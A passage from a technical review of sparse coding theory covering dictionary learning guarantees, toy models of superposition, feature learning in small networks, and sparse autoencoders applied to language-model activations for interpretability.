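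The rows of S are the sparsest vectors in that space. If there are 1,000 observations and each coefficient is non-zero with probability 0.1, a row of S has about 100 non-zero entries. A combination of two rows is non-zero wherever either row is, except where they cancel, so it has about 190 non-zero entries, and a combination of three has about 271. Combining many rows creates more chances for cancellation, but the proof shows that with random coefficients they are very unlikely to cancel often enough to make the result as sparse as a single row. On the order of n log n observations are enough to make the dictionary unique in this way. Very sparse codes require at least that order, because every atom has to appear at least once.

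Searching directly for the sparsest vector is intractable, so Spielman and colleagues replace the count of non-zero entries with the L1 norm. They look for weights w that minimise ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1, where the constraint rules out the useless answer w = 0. This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. They use one of the observations as r.

To see why this helps, let b be the unknown code of that observation and let z = Aᵀw. The problem is then to minimise ‖zᵀS‖₁ subject to bᵀz = 1. With random sparse codes, ‖zᵀS‖₁ is roughly proportional to the sum of the absolute entries of z, so the best way to satisfy the constraint is to put all the weight on the largest entry of b. For example, if b is (3, 2, 0, 0), the first entry needs a weight of only 1/3, while the second would need 1/2. The solution wᵀX is then a multiple of the first row of S.

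This requires a clear gap between the two largest coefficients. If all the non-zero coefficients are 1 or −1, there is no gap, so another version of the algorithm uses the sum of two observations as r. When the two observations share exactly one atom, with the same sign, that atom's coefficient in the sum is 2 or −2, while the other non-zero coefficients are still 1 or −1. After solving many such programs, the algorithm keeps the sparsest n linearly independent solutions as the rows of S and computes A from them.

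The proof covers up to about √n active atoms per observation and requires on the order of n² log² n observations. The algorithm fails at slightly higher densities. The linear program's objective value for a single row of S grows with the fraction of non-zero entries, but for a blend of all the atoms in b it is about N/√n at any density. Once the number of active atoms exceeds the order of √(n log n), the blend has the lower value and the linear program returns a mixture. The required sample size looks larger than necessary. In simulations with only 5n ln n observations, the best variant solved nearly every case, and Spielman and colleagues conjecture that on the order of n log n observations are enough.

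The argument does not extend to overcomplete dictionaries. S then has m rows, but the rows of X span at most n dimensions, and there is usually no reason for that smaller space to contain any row of S.

### An algorithm for overcomplete dictionaries

*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) treats the overcomplete case, allowing m to be a constant multiple of n, with an algorithm much like Olshausen and Field's. Each atom must appear with probability of order k/m and each pair with probability of order k²/m², as if atoms appeared nearly independently. The non-zero coefficients must average to zero, be pairwise independent, and have absolute values of at least some constant C.

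The algorithm first needs a rough estimate of every atom. It takes two observations, u and v, and computes a weighted average over fresh observations x,

M = average of (x·u)(x·v)xxᵀ.

Suppose u and v share exactly one atom, a₁. An observation that contains a₁ tends to have large inner products with both. Reversing the sign of its a₁ coefficient reverses both products, so the weight (x·u)(x·v) keeps its sign and these observations add up in M instead of canceling. The other atoms contribute little by comparison, so M is close to a multiple of a₁a₁ᵀ and its leading singular vector is close to a₁. If u and v share no atom, M has no large singular value, and if they share two, it typically has two. The algorithm keeps the leading vector only if exactly one singular value is large and the vector isn't already on its list. It draws pairs until it has m atoms, though Arora and colleagues note that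 the method also works when m is unknown.

The next step finds the codes. Let bᵢ be the current estimate of atom aᵢ, and let B be the matrix of estimates. The encoder computes Bᵀx and sets every entry with an absolute value below C/2 to zero. It closely resembles the encoder of a sparse autoencoder because it doesn't solve an optimisation problem, but guarantees for training sparse autoencoders are a separate question. Each entry of Bᵀx is roughly the true coefficient plus interference from the other active atoms. With random signs, the interference is typically no more than about μ√k. If this is well below C/2 and the estimates are close enough, the encoder finds the correct support and signs with very high probability.

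The algorithm then updates each atom by adding a multiple of

the average of (x − Bs) sign(sᵢ).

Olshausen and Field's rule multiplies the residual by the coefficient itself, but the sign is easier to analyse. In observations that contain aᵢ, the other atoms have random signs relative to sᵢ, so their direct contributions average out. What remains is proportional to

aᵢ − (aᵢ·bᵢ)bᵢ,

plus an error of order k/n. This is the part of the true atom that the estimate misses, so the estimate moves towards the truth. For example, if bᵢ is 10 degrees away from aᵢ, the missing part is perpendicular to bᵢ and has length sin 10°, or 0.17. Adding half of it reduces the angle to about 5 degrees, and the next round reduces it to about 2.5.

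The objective is still not convex, but this no longer prevents convergence. If we knew the true codes, the squared error would be a convex function of the dictionary, and ordinary gradient descent would minimize it. The encoder gets the supports and signs right, so each step points in roughly the same direction as it would with the true codes. The distance to each true atom therefore shrinks by a constant factor per round until it is of order √(k/n). A more elaborate encoder makes the remaining error negligible.

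The initialisation and each round need about mk observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With N observations, the initialisation takes time of order mn²N and each round takes time of order mnN. The number of active atoms can be up to order 1/(μ log n). If a dictionary has twice as many atoms as dimensions, for example, μ is at least about 0.7/√n, so the limit is at best of order √n/log n. Earlier methods for overcomplete dictionaries either worked only with fewer active atoms or, according to Arora and colleagues, took time exponential in some natural parameter.

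### The √n limit in 4,000 dimensions

Suppose a network's activation has 4,000 dimensions. Leaving constants and logarithms aside, the limit is √4,000, or about 63 features active at once. With 8,000 atoms, that is 0.8 per cent of the dictionary. Each round would need about 500,000 activations and 16 trillion arithmetic operations, which is feasible. Without the improved encoder, the error floor would be about 0.13, or 7 degrees.

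The constants and logarithms are not small, though. Dividing 63 by the natural logarithm of 4,000 leaves about eight features. Coherence matters just as much. If the 8,000 atoms point in random directions, the largest cosine between any two is around 0.09, so 1/μ is only about 11 before dividing by the logarithm. The figure of 63 describes how the limit grows with n and is not a guarantee for any particular model.

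The initialisation gives an intuitive reason for the square root. Two observations share k²/m atoms on average, which is about 0.5 when k = 63 and m = 8,000. Around 31 per cent of pairs then share exactly one atom, which makes them useful. With the same m, the average rises to 5 at k = 200 and only about 3 per cent of pairs are useful. At k = 400, fewer than one pair in ten million is useful. The harder problem at high density is therefore finding good initial estimates. Once the algorithm has them, the encoder can handle far more than √n active atoms if the supports are uniformly random.

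A dictionary can still be identifiable when the number of active atoms exceeds √n. A typical dictionary in 4,000 dimensions has a spark of 4,001, so with enough noiseless data the uniqueness theorems allow up to 2,000 active atoms. There is a wide gap between this limit and what efficient algorithms can provably recover. For complete dictionaries, a later algorithm that Wu and Yu cite closes much of the gap, because its guarantee allows the number of active atoms to grow in proportion to n. For overcomplete dictionaries, Arora and colleagues report that even in experiments, alternating methods don't seem to work much beyond their bound.

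### Which assumptions carry the proofs

The guarantees differ as much in their assumptions as in their conclusions. The table omits constants from the numbers of observations and active atoms.

| | Gribonval and Schnass; Wu and Yu | Schnass | Spielman and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof gives | true dictionary is a local L1 minimum | local minimum of the K-SVD objective at or near the truth | full recovery | full recovery, up to a small error |
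| Dictionary | complete, incoherent | tight frame, may be overcomplete | any complete one | incoherent, may be overcomplete |
| Codes | random supports, Gaussian values | decaying values in random order | random supports, symmetric values | nearly independent supports, no very small values |
| Active atoms | 1/μ² | k largest must stand out | √n | 1/(μ log n) |
| Observations | m log m | m³n, ignoring logarithms | n² log² n | mk per round, ignoring logarithms |
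| Noise | none | allowed | none | small |

Random supports are essential to the overcomplete algorithm. Suppose two features, such as whiskers and fur, always occur together. Any two observations that share one of them share both, so M has two large singular values and the algorithm rejects that pair of observations. It never finds either atom, and it never stops, because it runs until it has found m atoms. A good starting point would not fully solve the problem. The error in the update stays small only because any other given atom is usually absent when aᵢ is present. An atom that always occurs with aᵢ and has a non-zero cosine to it biases every step.

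The signs of the coefficients also matter. If they can only be positive, as is usual in sparse autoencoders, the contributions of the other atoms no longer average out, and each update moves partly in their common direction. Subtracting the mean observation might fix much of this, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The assumption that atoms appear with similar frequencies is easy to overlook. An atom 1,000 times rarer than the others gets updates 1,000 times smaller, because 1,000 times fewer observations contain it, and a random pair of observations is a million times less likely to share it. In a sample of mk observations with k = 63, an ordinary atom appears about 4,000 times and the rare one about four times. Features in a language model could well differ this much in frequency, since far more sentences are in French than mention a particular village.

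Incoherence helps prevent the encoder from selecting atoms that are absent from an observation. If a₁ and a₂ have a cosine of 0.9 and an observation contains only a₁ with coefficient 1, its inner product with a₂ is 0.9. The threshold is at most 0.5 in Arora and colleagues' normalisation, so the encoder selects both atoms. Olshausen and Field's slower inference could rule out a₂ because a₁ already accounts for the observation, but a single thresholding pass cannot.

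These conditions are sufficient for the proofs, but an algorithm may still succeed when they do not hold. Practitioners normally skip the pairwise initialisation and start from random vectors or data points. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this often works and that the simple methods had outperformed earlier algorithms with guarantees, but they could not explain why a random start is good enough.

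## Small networks trained on data drawn from a sparse model

Dictionary learning algorithms are designed to find atoms. An ordinary neural network is trained for a different task, such as classifying images, without any explicit use of a dictionary. If its inputs are sums of atoms, those atoms may still appear in its weights. Researchers can test this with synthetic data, because they choose the dictionary and can compare it with what the network has learned.

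### A label that depends on a few atoms

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, analysed a classifier whose inputs follow x = As without noise. The code s is a list of m zeros and ones that shows which patterns are present. The label y is +1 or −1 depending on how many of q relevant patterns are present, and the other patterns are background. For example, the label might be +1 when more than half of the q patterns are present, or when an odd number of them are. In an image, rectangles might help to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes while other shapes are irrelevant.

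The two labels must be equally common, and each relevant atom must have the same positive covariance γ with the label. Background atoms appear independently of everything else, each with probability p, which is at most 1/2. In the main version of the theory the atoms are perpendicular, so they can't outnumber the dimensions. Inputs are still sums of atoms, as in the sparse model, but the code need not be sparse. In the simulations p is 1/2, so each input contains about half of the background atoms.

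The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes w·x + b and clips the result to between 0 and 1, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the neurons. Because the atoms are perpendicular, the inner product of x with the sum of the relevant atoms equals the number of relevant atoms present. The label depends only on this number, so 3(q + 1) neurons are enough, with weight vectors that all point along that sum and thresholds that differ. Finding the right sum is difficult because there are many candidates, about 75 million when five of 100 atoms are relevant.

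Gradient descent finds it quickly. Shi, Wei and Liang start the network so that its output is zero for every input, and subtract the mean from the data. The first step then moves each neuron's weights along

the average of y·x, counting only inputs for which the neuron is not clipped,

with a sign and size that depend on the neuron's output weight. The component of this average along atom aⱼ is the average of y·sⱼ over the same inputs. A neuron adds up contributions from a great many atoms, so whether it is clipped hardly depends on the few relevant ones. The component is therefore close to a constant times γ if aⱼ is relevant. If aⱼ is a background atom, its presence carries no information about the label and the component is close to zero. A penalty on large weights, set to the right strength, cancels the random starting weights, which leaves w pointing roughly along the sum of the relevant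 atoms or its negative.

Suppose there are three relevant atoms, each present independently with probability 1/2, and the label y is +1 when at least two are present and −1 otherwise. When a₁ is present, y is +1 three-quarters of the time, so it averages 1/2. Since a₁ is present in half the inputs, γ is 1/4. The average of y·x over all inputs is then (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)/4, with no contribution from the background atoms.

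One step is not always enough, because the small errors along the m − q background atoms can together outweigh the signal when background patterns are common. After the first step, each background atom has less influence on whether a neuron is clipped, so the errors in the second step are smaller relative to the signal. In a simulation with 100 atoms, five of them relevant, and an odd-or-even label, a classifier trained on the neurons was right about 52 per cent of the time after one step and nearly always after two. After the second step, the weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the target direction. The remaining steps mostly adjust how the network combines its neurons.

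The atoms appear in the neurons only as a sum, a₁ + a₂ + … + a_q. Someone who inspected the trained weights could not split this direction into its parts, for the same reason that nobody can split the vector for "tie" into senses without looking at other words. The background atoms would contribute almost nothing to the weights.

### What the two lower bounds prove

Shi, Wei and Liang compare the network with methods that fix their features before seeing any data and then fit only a linear combination of them. Suppose there are F fixed features with values between −1 and 1, and the vector of fitted weights has length at most B. Then for odd q greater than 3 and at most m/16, some data distribution in the family forces an average loss of at least

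p(1 − √(2F)·B/2^q).

The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × output), which is 1 for a network that always outputs zero. With 41 relevant atoms, a million features and B = 1,000, the fraction in the bracket is less than one in a million, so the loss can't fall noticeably below p. The trained network can reach any positive loss, however small, with a number of neurons polynomial in q.

The proof uses parity labels, which record whether the number of active atoms in a subset is odd or even. Under uniform inputs, the parities of two different subsets are uncorrelated, so a moderate number of fixed functions can approximate only a few of the exponentially many parities. For any one subset, a small set of features gives zero loss, but choosing those features requires knowing the subset. The theorem therefore shows that the features must depend on the data. A method that first recovered the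 atoms by independent component analysis and then fitted the labels would also use data-dependent features, so the result isn't specific to neural networks.

Neither the guarantee for the network nor the lower bound for fixed-feature methods is tight for small problems. The guarantee requires on the order of q¹² neurons, which is 244 million for q = 5, but the simulated network worked with a few hundred. The lower bound falls to zero for q = 5 with 512 fixed features and B = 1. The fixed-feature methods were still much less accurate than the network in simulations, which is useful evidence but does not test the theorem.

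The second lower bound applies when the inputs have no structure, so every pattern, relevant or not, is present independently with probability 1/2. It covers algorithms that use the data only to estimate probabilities to within some tolerance τ, which includes training on small random batches and nearly all other common methods. Such an algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing on every problem in the family only if either the number of estimates or 1/τ is at least half the cube root of the number of possible subsets. For 20 relevant atoms out of 1,000, this threshold is about 35 trillion. In the simulations without input structure, all three methods performed at about chance level.

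Parities are again the hard cases. Suppose the label is +1 when an odd number of three relevant atoms is present. If each atom is present independently with probability 1/2, knowing that a₁ is present leaves both labels equally likely, so γ is zero and the first gradient step gives no information about which atoms are relevant. If half of the inputs are changed so that the three atoms appear all together or not at all, γ rises to 1/4 under the same labelling rule, and the network can find the atoms.

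This is a good demonstration that the inputs can determine whether a network learns a rule. It supports a narrower claim than the conclusion that input structure is crucial, because the theorem concerns the hardest labels in the family. The majority label with three atoms also had independent, evenly balanced patterns, and its γ was 1/4. The helpful structure is a dependence among the relevant atoms, which makes them harder to identify from unlabelled data but here helps the classifier find their sum.

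Shi, Wei and Liang looked for a similar effect in photographs. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and used it to label a mixture of those images and random Gaussian noise. A second network trained on the mixture learned the images about as well as usual but learned the noise more slowly and less accurately. The noise differs from photographs in many ways besides lacking a dictionary, so the result is stronger evidence for the importance of input structure in general than for the sparse model in particular.

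### Features squeezed through too few dimensions

A network with more features than dimensions faces another problem. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it with a very small model. (Most of them worked at Anthropic, an AI company.) The input is the code itself, a list s of m features. Each feature is zero with some probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to n numbers and then tries to restore it:

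x = As, ŝ = ReLU(Aᵀx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of m adjustable offsets, or biases. Training chooses A and b to minimise the average of

I₁(s₁ − ŝ₁)² + I₂(s₂ − ŝ₂)² + … + Iₘ(sₘ − ŝₘ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The columns of A need not have unit length here, and a column of length zero means that the network has dropped the feature. Unlike in dictionary learning, the network designs the dictionary itself.

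With 20 features of decreasing importance, five dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, starting with antipodal pairs, in which two features have exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never used overlapping directions. When directions overlap, one active feature produces false readings on others, and a purely linear output cannot remove those readings.

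Two features and one dimension are enough to show the trade-off. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and their importances are 1 and I. A network can store their difference, x = s₁ − s₂, and read them out as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Both readings are correct unless both features are active, in which case x is zero and both readings are wrong, so the average loss is (1 + I)p². The network can instead store one feature perfectly and always guess the mean p for the other, which gives an average loss of p(1 − p) times the importance of the dropped feature.

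| Importance of the second feature | When features are common | When features are rare | Changeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | drop the second | share the dimension | p = 1/12 |
| 1 | drop either | share the dimension | p = 1/3 |
| 10 | drop the first | share the dimension | p = 1/12 |

Elhage and colleagues trained networks across this range of importances and found three regions with sharp boundaries. The second feature was absent in one, shared the dimension in another and had it to itself in the third. They call the jumps between regions phase changes. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that a diagram of these regions shows the solutions training reached, which may not be the best ones. They also mention Tom McGrath's exact calculation for the version without biases, which revealed another region. There, both features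 are common and important, and the network can point them in the same direction and confuse them.

The ReLU is essential for reading the features back. Shi, Li and colleagues show that the best linear readout of s₁ from s₁ − s₂ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout leaves only a fraction p/(1 − p) of the variance unexplained, or about 1 per cent when p is 0.01. A linear test on a network's activations can therefore give a poor score for a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

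### Five features in a plane

When five equally important features must share two dimensions and each is active 5 per cent of the time, the best solution Elhage and colleagues found arranges the feature directions in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81.

Suppose that only the first feature is active, with value 1, and the atoms have unit length. The five inner products with x are 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0. Lengthening every atom to about 1.2 and using a bias of −0.45 removes the 0.31s as well, and makes the outputs exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). But these settings are exact only when the active feature has value 1. A value of 0.5 would come out as 0.28, and any value below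 0.31 would come out as 0. Training therefore produces a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and atoms somewhat longer than unit length.

The errors are worse when two features are active. Suppose that, with the same settings, the first and third features both equal 1. Their own readings fall below zero because they point in nearly opposite directions, while the reading for the second feature, which lies between them, is 0.45. The output therefore indicates only the second feature, which is absent. With independent features, about 20 per cent of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2 per cent have more, so the arrangement helps overall, but it would be useless if the features were active half the time.

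To describe such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality as

‖aᵢ‖² / [(âᵢ·a₁)² + (âᵢ·a₂)² + … + (âᵢ·aₘ)²],

where âᵢ is aᵢ scaled to unit length. It equals 1 for a feature that no other overlaps, and for the pentagon it is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction corresponded to a known shape.

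| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The network packs its features into small groups of this kind and places the groups in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different groups don't interfere. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons repelling each other would spread out on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the geometry is partly peculiar to their model and may be "too elegant to be true" of real networks. To find it, they also had to train each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss, because gradient descent worked poorly with only two dimensions.

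The pentagon becomes irregular when some features are active more often than others. The other directions move away from a feature that is active more often and towards one that is active less often. If a feature becomes rare enough, the network stops representing it and the other four form two antipodal pairs. Features that occur together tend to get perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there isn't room. Elhage and colleagues tested six features in three pairs, where the two features in a pair were always active together. When the data was sparse, the six directions formed a hexagon with each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair merged into a single direction, its principal component, and no method could then recover the two features separately from the activations.

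### Partial and full representation

A pentagon arrangement contains only five features, while a language model may have millions. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, 50 of them active on average, and varied the number of dimensions n.

With few dimensions, the features split into two groups, although they were all statistically identical. Some had directions with a length of around 1, and the others had a length close to 0. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As the number of dimensions, n, grew, the number of represented features also grew and always exceeded n. Eventually every feature was represented, a phase called full representation.

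The transition comes from comparing two costs. Let k be the average number of active features, and let σ² be the variance of a feature's value when it is active. For sparse features, the loss per feature is approximately

(k/m) × (the mean squared value of an active feature) if the network drops them all,

(2σ²k²/(nm)) log(m/k) if it represents them all.

The loss from dropping features doesn't depend on n, while the loss from interference shrinks as n grows. The two are comparable when n is of order k log(m/k), or about 265 dimensions here, ignoring the constant. The threshold in compressed sensing has the same form. Doubling the dimensions halves the loss well above the transition, but extra dimensions help little well below it, because most of the loss there comes from the dropped features.

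Guo and colleagues derived these formulas by treating the interference as Gaussian noise, and the trained networks followed the predicted trends. If some features are moderately more common than others, the network represents the rare ones last, so it needs more dimensions to represent every feature. But the total loss is lower because the common features get more of the space. The theory covers mostly independent features, and Guo and colleagues did not test it on language model activations.

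When a network represents only some of a set of identical features, which ones it drops depends only on chance in the initial weights or the training data. Two networks trained on the same distribution could therefore represent different features, and even a perfect dictionary learning method would then return different results for them.

Sparsity may also not be quite the right condition for sharing. Shi, Li and colleagues describe an earlier model by Adam Scherlis and others, with a quadratic loss and independent features of mean zero and variance one. In that model, sharing can be optimal only if the features' kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition, after centring, when it is active less than about 21 per cent of the time. Heavy tails, which let independent component analysis tell atoms apart, therefore also make overlapping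 them worthwhile in this model.

### Which features reach a neuron

The toy model does not tie each feature to a single neuron, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. If O is a rotation of the n-dimensional space, replacing A with OA leaves every output unchanged, because (OA)ᵀ(OA) = AᵀA. For example, two perpendicular features could lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, and both neurons would then respond to both features without any superposition.

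The neuron axes become special once each neuron applies its own nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer, so that x = ReLU(As), and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. Neurons tended to represent one feature each when features were dense, but more of them became polysemantic, responding to several features, as features became sparser. Some networks contained both kinds of neuron. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. They also note, as a weakness of the task, that it doesn't require a nonlinear hidden layer, so the trained networks bypass the ReLU where possible.

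"Toy Models of Superposition" reports stronger evidence that features can share neurons, from a network trained to compute the absolute value of each feature. Computing each one separately would take two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. When the features were sparse, the network computed many absolute values with shared neurons, which suggests that networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them.

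Neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them for every feature. According to Shi, Li and colleagues, Victor Lecomte and others studied such networks and found that the random starting weights sometimes caused several features to share a neuron. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity then kept those features together. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that features outnumber dimensions.

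What a network represents depends as much on its task as on the size of its hidden layer. The classifier of Shi, Wei and Liang has more neurons than atoms, but its neurons cluster around a single direction because the label depends only on a count. The network of Elhage and colleagues has to reproduce every feature, so it represents as many as it can. Even if dictionary learning worked perfectly on the classifier's hidden layer, it would show what the label requires but little about the hundred patterns that generated the inputs.

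### From data to activations

Elhage and colleagues built the equation x = As into their network, so their experiments can't show that it holds for other networks. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that it does. For a chosen list of m properties of the input, with values s, the hypothesis states that x ≈ As for typical inputs, with one fixed A. The properties can be complicated nonlinear functions of the input, but the activation x must be approximately linear in them. The hypothesis doesn't require the properties to be sparse, to outnumber the dimensions, or to be recoverable from x. Whether it holds also depends on the list, since a network could be linear in one set of properties and not in another.

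Elhage and colleagues expect networks to represent features linearly because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and the next layer can read a feature from a direction with a single inner product. They accept that networks could represent features nonlinearly but think this would usually be inefficient.

Klindt and colleagues make a more ambitious argument, in which hidden factors produce the data through an unknown nonlinear process and a network turns the data into activations through another. They cite a theorem by Patrik Reizinger and others showing that, under certain conditions, the two nonlinearities cancel and the activations are a linear function of the factors. If the factors are also sparse, sparse coding can undo this linear map and recover the factors up to order and scale.

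The theorem applies to classifiers and assumes that the factors lie on a sphere and cluster around a centre for each class. The log-probability of a class is then an inner product between the factors and the class centre, plus a term that all classes share. A classifier with a linear last layer computes its log-probabilities in the same way, from inner products between the activation and a weight vector for each class. At the global minimum of the training loss, the classifier's probabilities match the true ones. With enough varied classes, they can match for every input only if the activation is linear in the factors.

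But the theorem assumes as many dimensions as factors (n = m), while in superposition there are more factors than dimensions (m > n). Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but don't resolve it. It is serious because an activation with fewer than m dimensions can't reproduce class probabilities that depend on m independent combinations of the factors, so the classifier never reaches the minimum on which the proof relies. Where the theorem applies, A is square, and methods for complete dictionaries are enough to undo A. For an overcomplete dictionary, linearity is still an assumption.

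The reasoning might still hold if the class probabilities depended on only n combinations of the m factors. The activation would then be linear in those combinations, and therefore in the factors, and sparsity might make the factors recoverable. But nobody has shown that the tasks of real networks meet this condition.

Two other assumptions of the theorem fit sparse coding poorly. The theorem's factors are dense and lie on a sphere, whereas sparse coding needs sparse factors in ordinary space. The theorem also requires every factor to matter for the task, but the background atoms of Shi, Wei and Liang do not, and their network discards them while classifying almost perfectly.

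The argument appeared in a journal in 2026 as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. It has some experimental support. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) compared toy models in superposition with one another. Similarity scores typically rose when sparse codes replaced the original neurons, and the same happened with image-recognition networks. We would expect this if the networks shared features but mixed them differently. The result doesn't establish that the mixing is linear or that the codes contain the true factors.

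Even a perfectly linear representation would not record which colour belongs to which shape. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle and a red square. If the activation is the sum of directions for blue, triangle, red and square, it is identical for a red triangle and a blue square. To tell these cases apart, the network would need further features, such as one for "blue triangle", and their number grows quickly with the number of colours and shapes.

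The last step of the argument is to check the recovered features, which is hard when the true ones are unknown. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is easier for people to interpret than any mixture of features, so they propose judging the recovered features by how interpretable they are. One test asks people to find the odd word in a list that is supposed to share a feature. In earlier work on word vectors that they cite, people were right 57 per cent of the time with the original coordinates and 71 per cent with sparse codes. But the right answer can depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the odd word is "android" if the feature is fruit, and "orange" if it is operating systems.

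## Sparse autoencoders on language-model activations

Nobody knows the features of a language model in advance, but its activations are easy to collect. If the activations are sparse sums of feature directions, researchers can apply dictionary learning to them as they would to image patches.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a new activation vector for every token at every layer, so "tie" gets a different vector in each sentence. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Part of that output comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons that each apply a nonlinearity such as ReLU.

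Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted a single dictionary to activations from every layer of BERT, a 12-layer model with 768-dimensional activations. They required non-negative coefficients, which they found by iterative optimisation. One atom separated the verb "left" from the word's other uses. By layer 4, its coefficient alone identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another atom responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)", which made up none of its 200 strongest examples at layer 6 but 95.5 per cent at layer 10.

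Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, replaced the iterative optimisation with a sparse autoencoder. They applied it mainly to the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a latent, they had a language model describe it from examples of text that activated it, then use the description to predict its activity on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, latents scored much higher on average than the original coordinates, random directions, or the components from PCA and ICA. This advantage shrank with depth, with ICA doing about as well by layer 4 and latents scoring little better than any of the alternatives in the final layer. Individual scores varied widely, and those of the first five latents in one dictionary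 ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

### The autoencoder's equations

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they had trained on 100 billion tokens. They first considered training models to have readable neurons by forcing few neurons to be active at once. This failed even when only one neuron could be active at a time, because a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several contexts, can give a lower loss than a neuron that responds to only one. Suppose four equally common contexts are each followed by a different token, and a single neuron can only be on or off. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two contexts, the model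 always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues therefore decomposed the activations after training instead.

For an activation x, their autoencoder computes

s = ReLU(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = As + b,

and training adjusts A, W, b and c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ).

The penalty needs no absolute values because the ReLU makes every coefficient non-negative. Most of this corresponds directly to the generative model.

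| Autoencoder | Generative model |
|---|---|
| Decoder matrix A, with unit-length columns | The dictionary and its atoms |
| Hidden layer s, with m latents | The code, restricted to non-negative values |
| Reconstruction error x − x̂ | The noise |
| ℓ1 penalty | An exponential prior on each coefficient, the positive half of a Laplacian |
| Bias b | A constant offset, which x = As lacks |
| Encoder, W and c | No counterpart: it estimates s from x |

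The encoder performs amortised inference, meaning that once W and c are trained, it computes each new code in a single pass. If s is held fixed, a gradient step on the squared error changes atom i in proportion to sᵢ(x − x̂), which is Olshausen and Field's learning rule. Their method, however, finds the code for each input by iterative optimisation.

Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder partly for speed. They trained on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Yun and colleagues' optimisation took up to 1,000 steps per code, and each step takes about as much computation as two passes through an encoder. Bricken and colleagues describe Yun and colleagues' dictionary as undercomplete, although Yun and colleagues write that the number of dictionary elements, m, is typically larger than the activation dimension, n. Most of the dictionaries in *Towards Monosemanticity*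 are overcomplete, and its analysis concentrates on one with 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron.

### When atoms cannot compete

Each latent's value depends only on x, so the autoencoder has the same weakness as the thresholding encoder in Arora and colleagues' algorithm. It can't use the fact that one atom already explains the input to rule out a similar one. Cunningham and colleagues used tied weights, so each encoder row is the atom itself. If a₁ and a₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a threshold high enough to keep the second latent at zero on an input equal to a₁ would also miss a₂ whenever a₂ is present at a strength below 0.8.

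Separate encoder weights fix this case. The row (a₁ − 0.8a₂)/0.36 has an inner product of 1 with a₁ and 0 with a₂, and a similar row isolates a₂. However, each row has a length of about 1.67, so it amplifies noise. Bricken and colleagues observed a similar pattern in their trained autoencoders, where latents with similar atoms had encoder rows that tilted away from each other. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

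With more atoms than dimensions, the repair isn't always possible. In the earlier example of three atoms in the plane, a₂ = a₁ + a₃, so if w is the encoder row for a₂, then w·a₂ = w·a₁ + w·a₃. If the latent must stay inactive for a₁ alone and for a₃ alone at every strength up to 1, its threshold must be at least the larger of those two terms, which is at least half of w·a₂. An input along a₂ can therefore activate the latent only at a strength above 1/2, whatever w is. Iterative sparse coding with a small penalty would find a₂ at much lower strengths.

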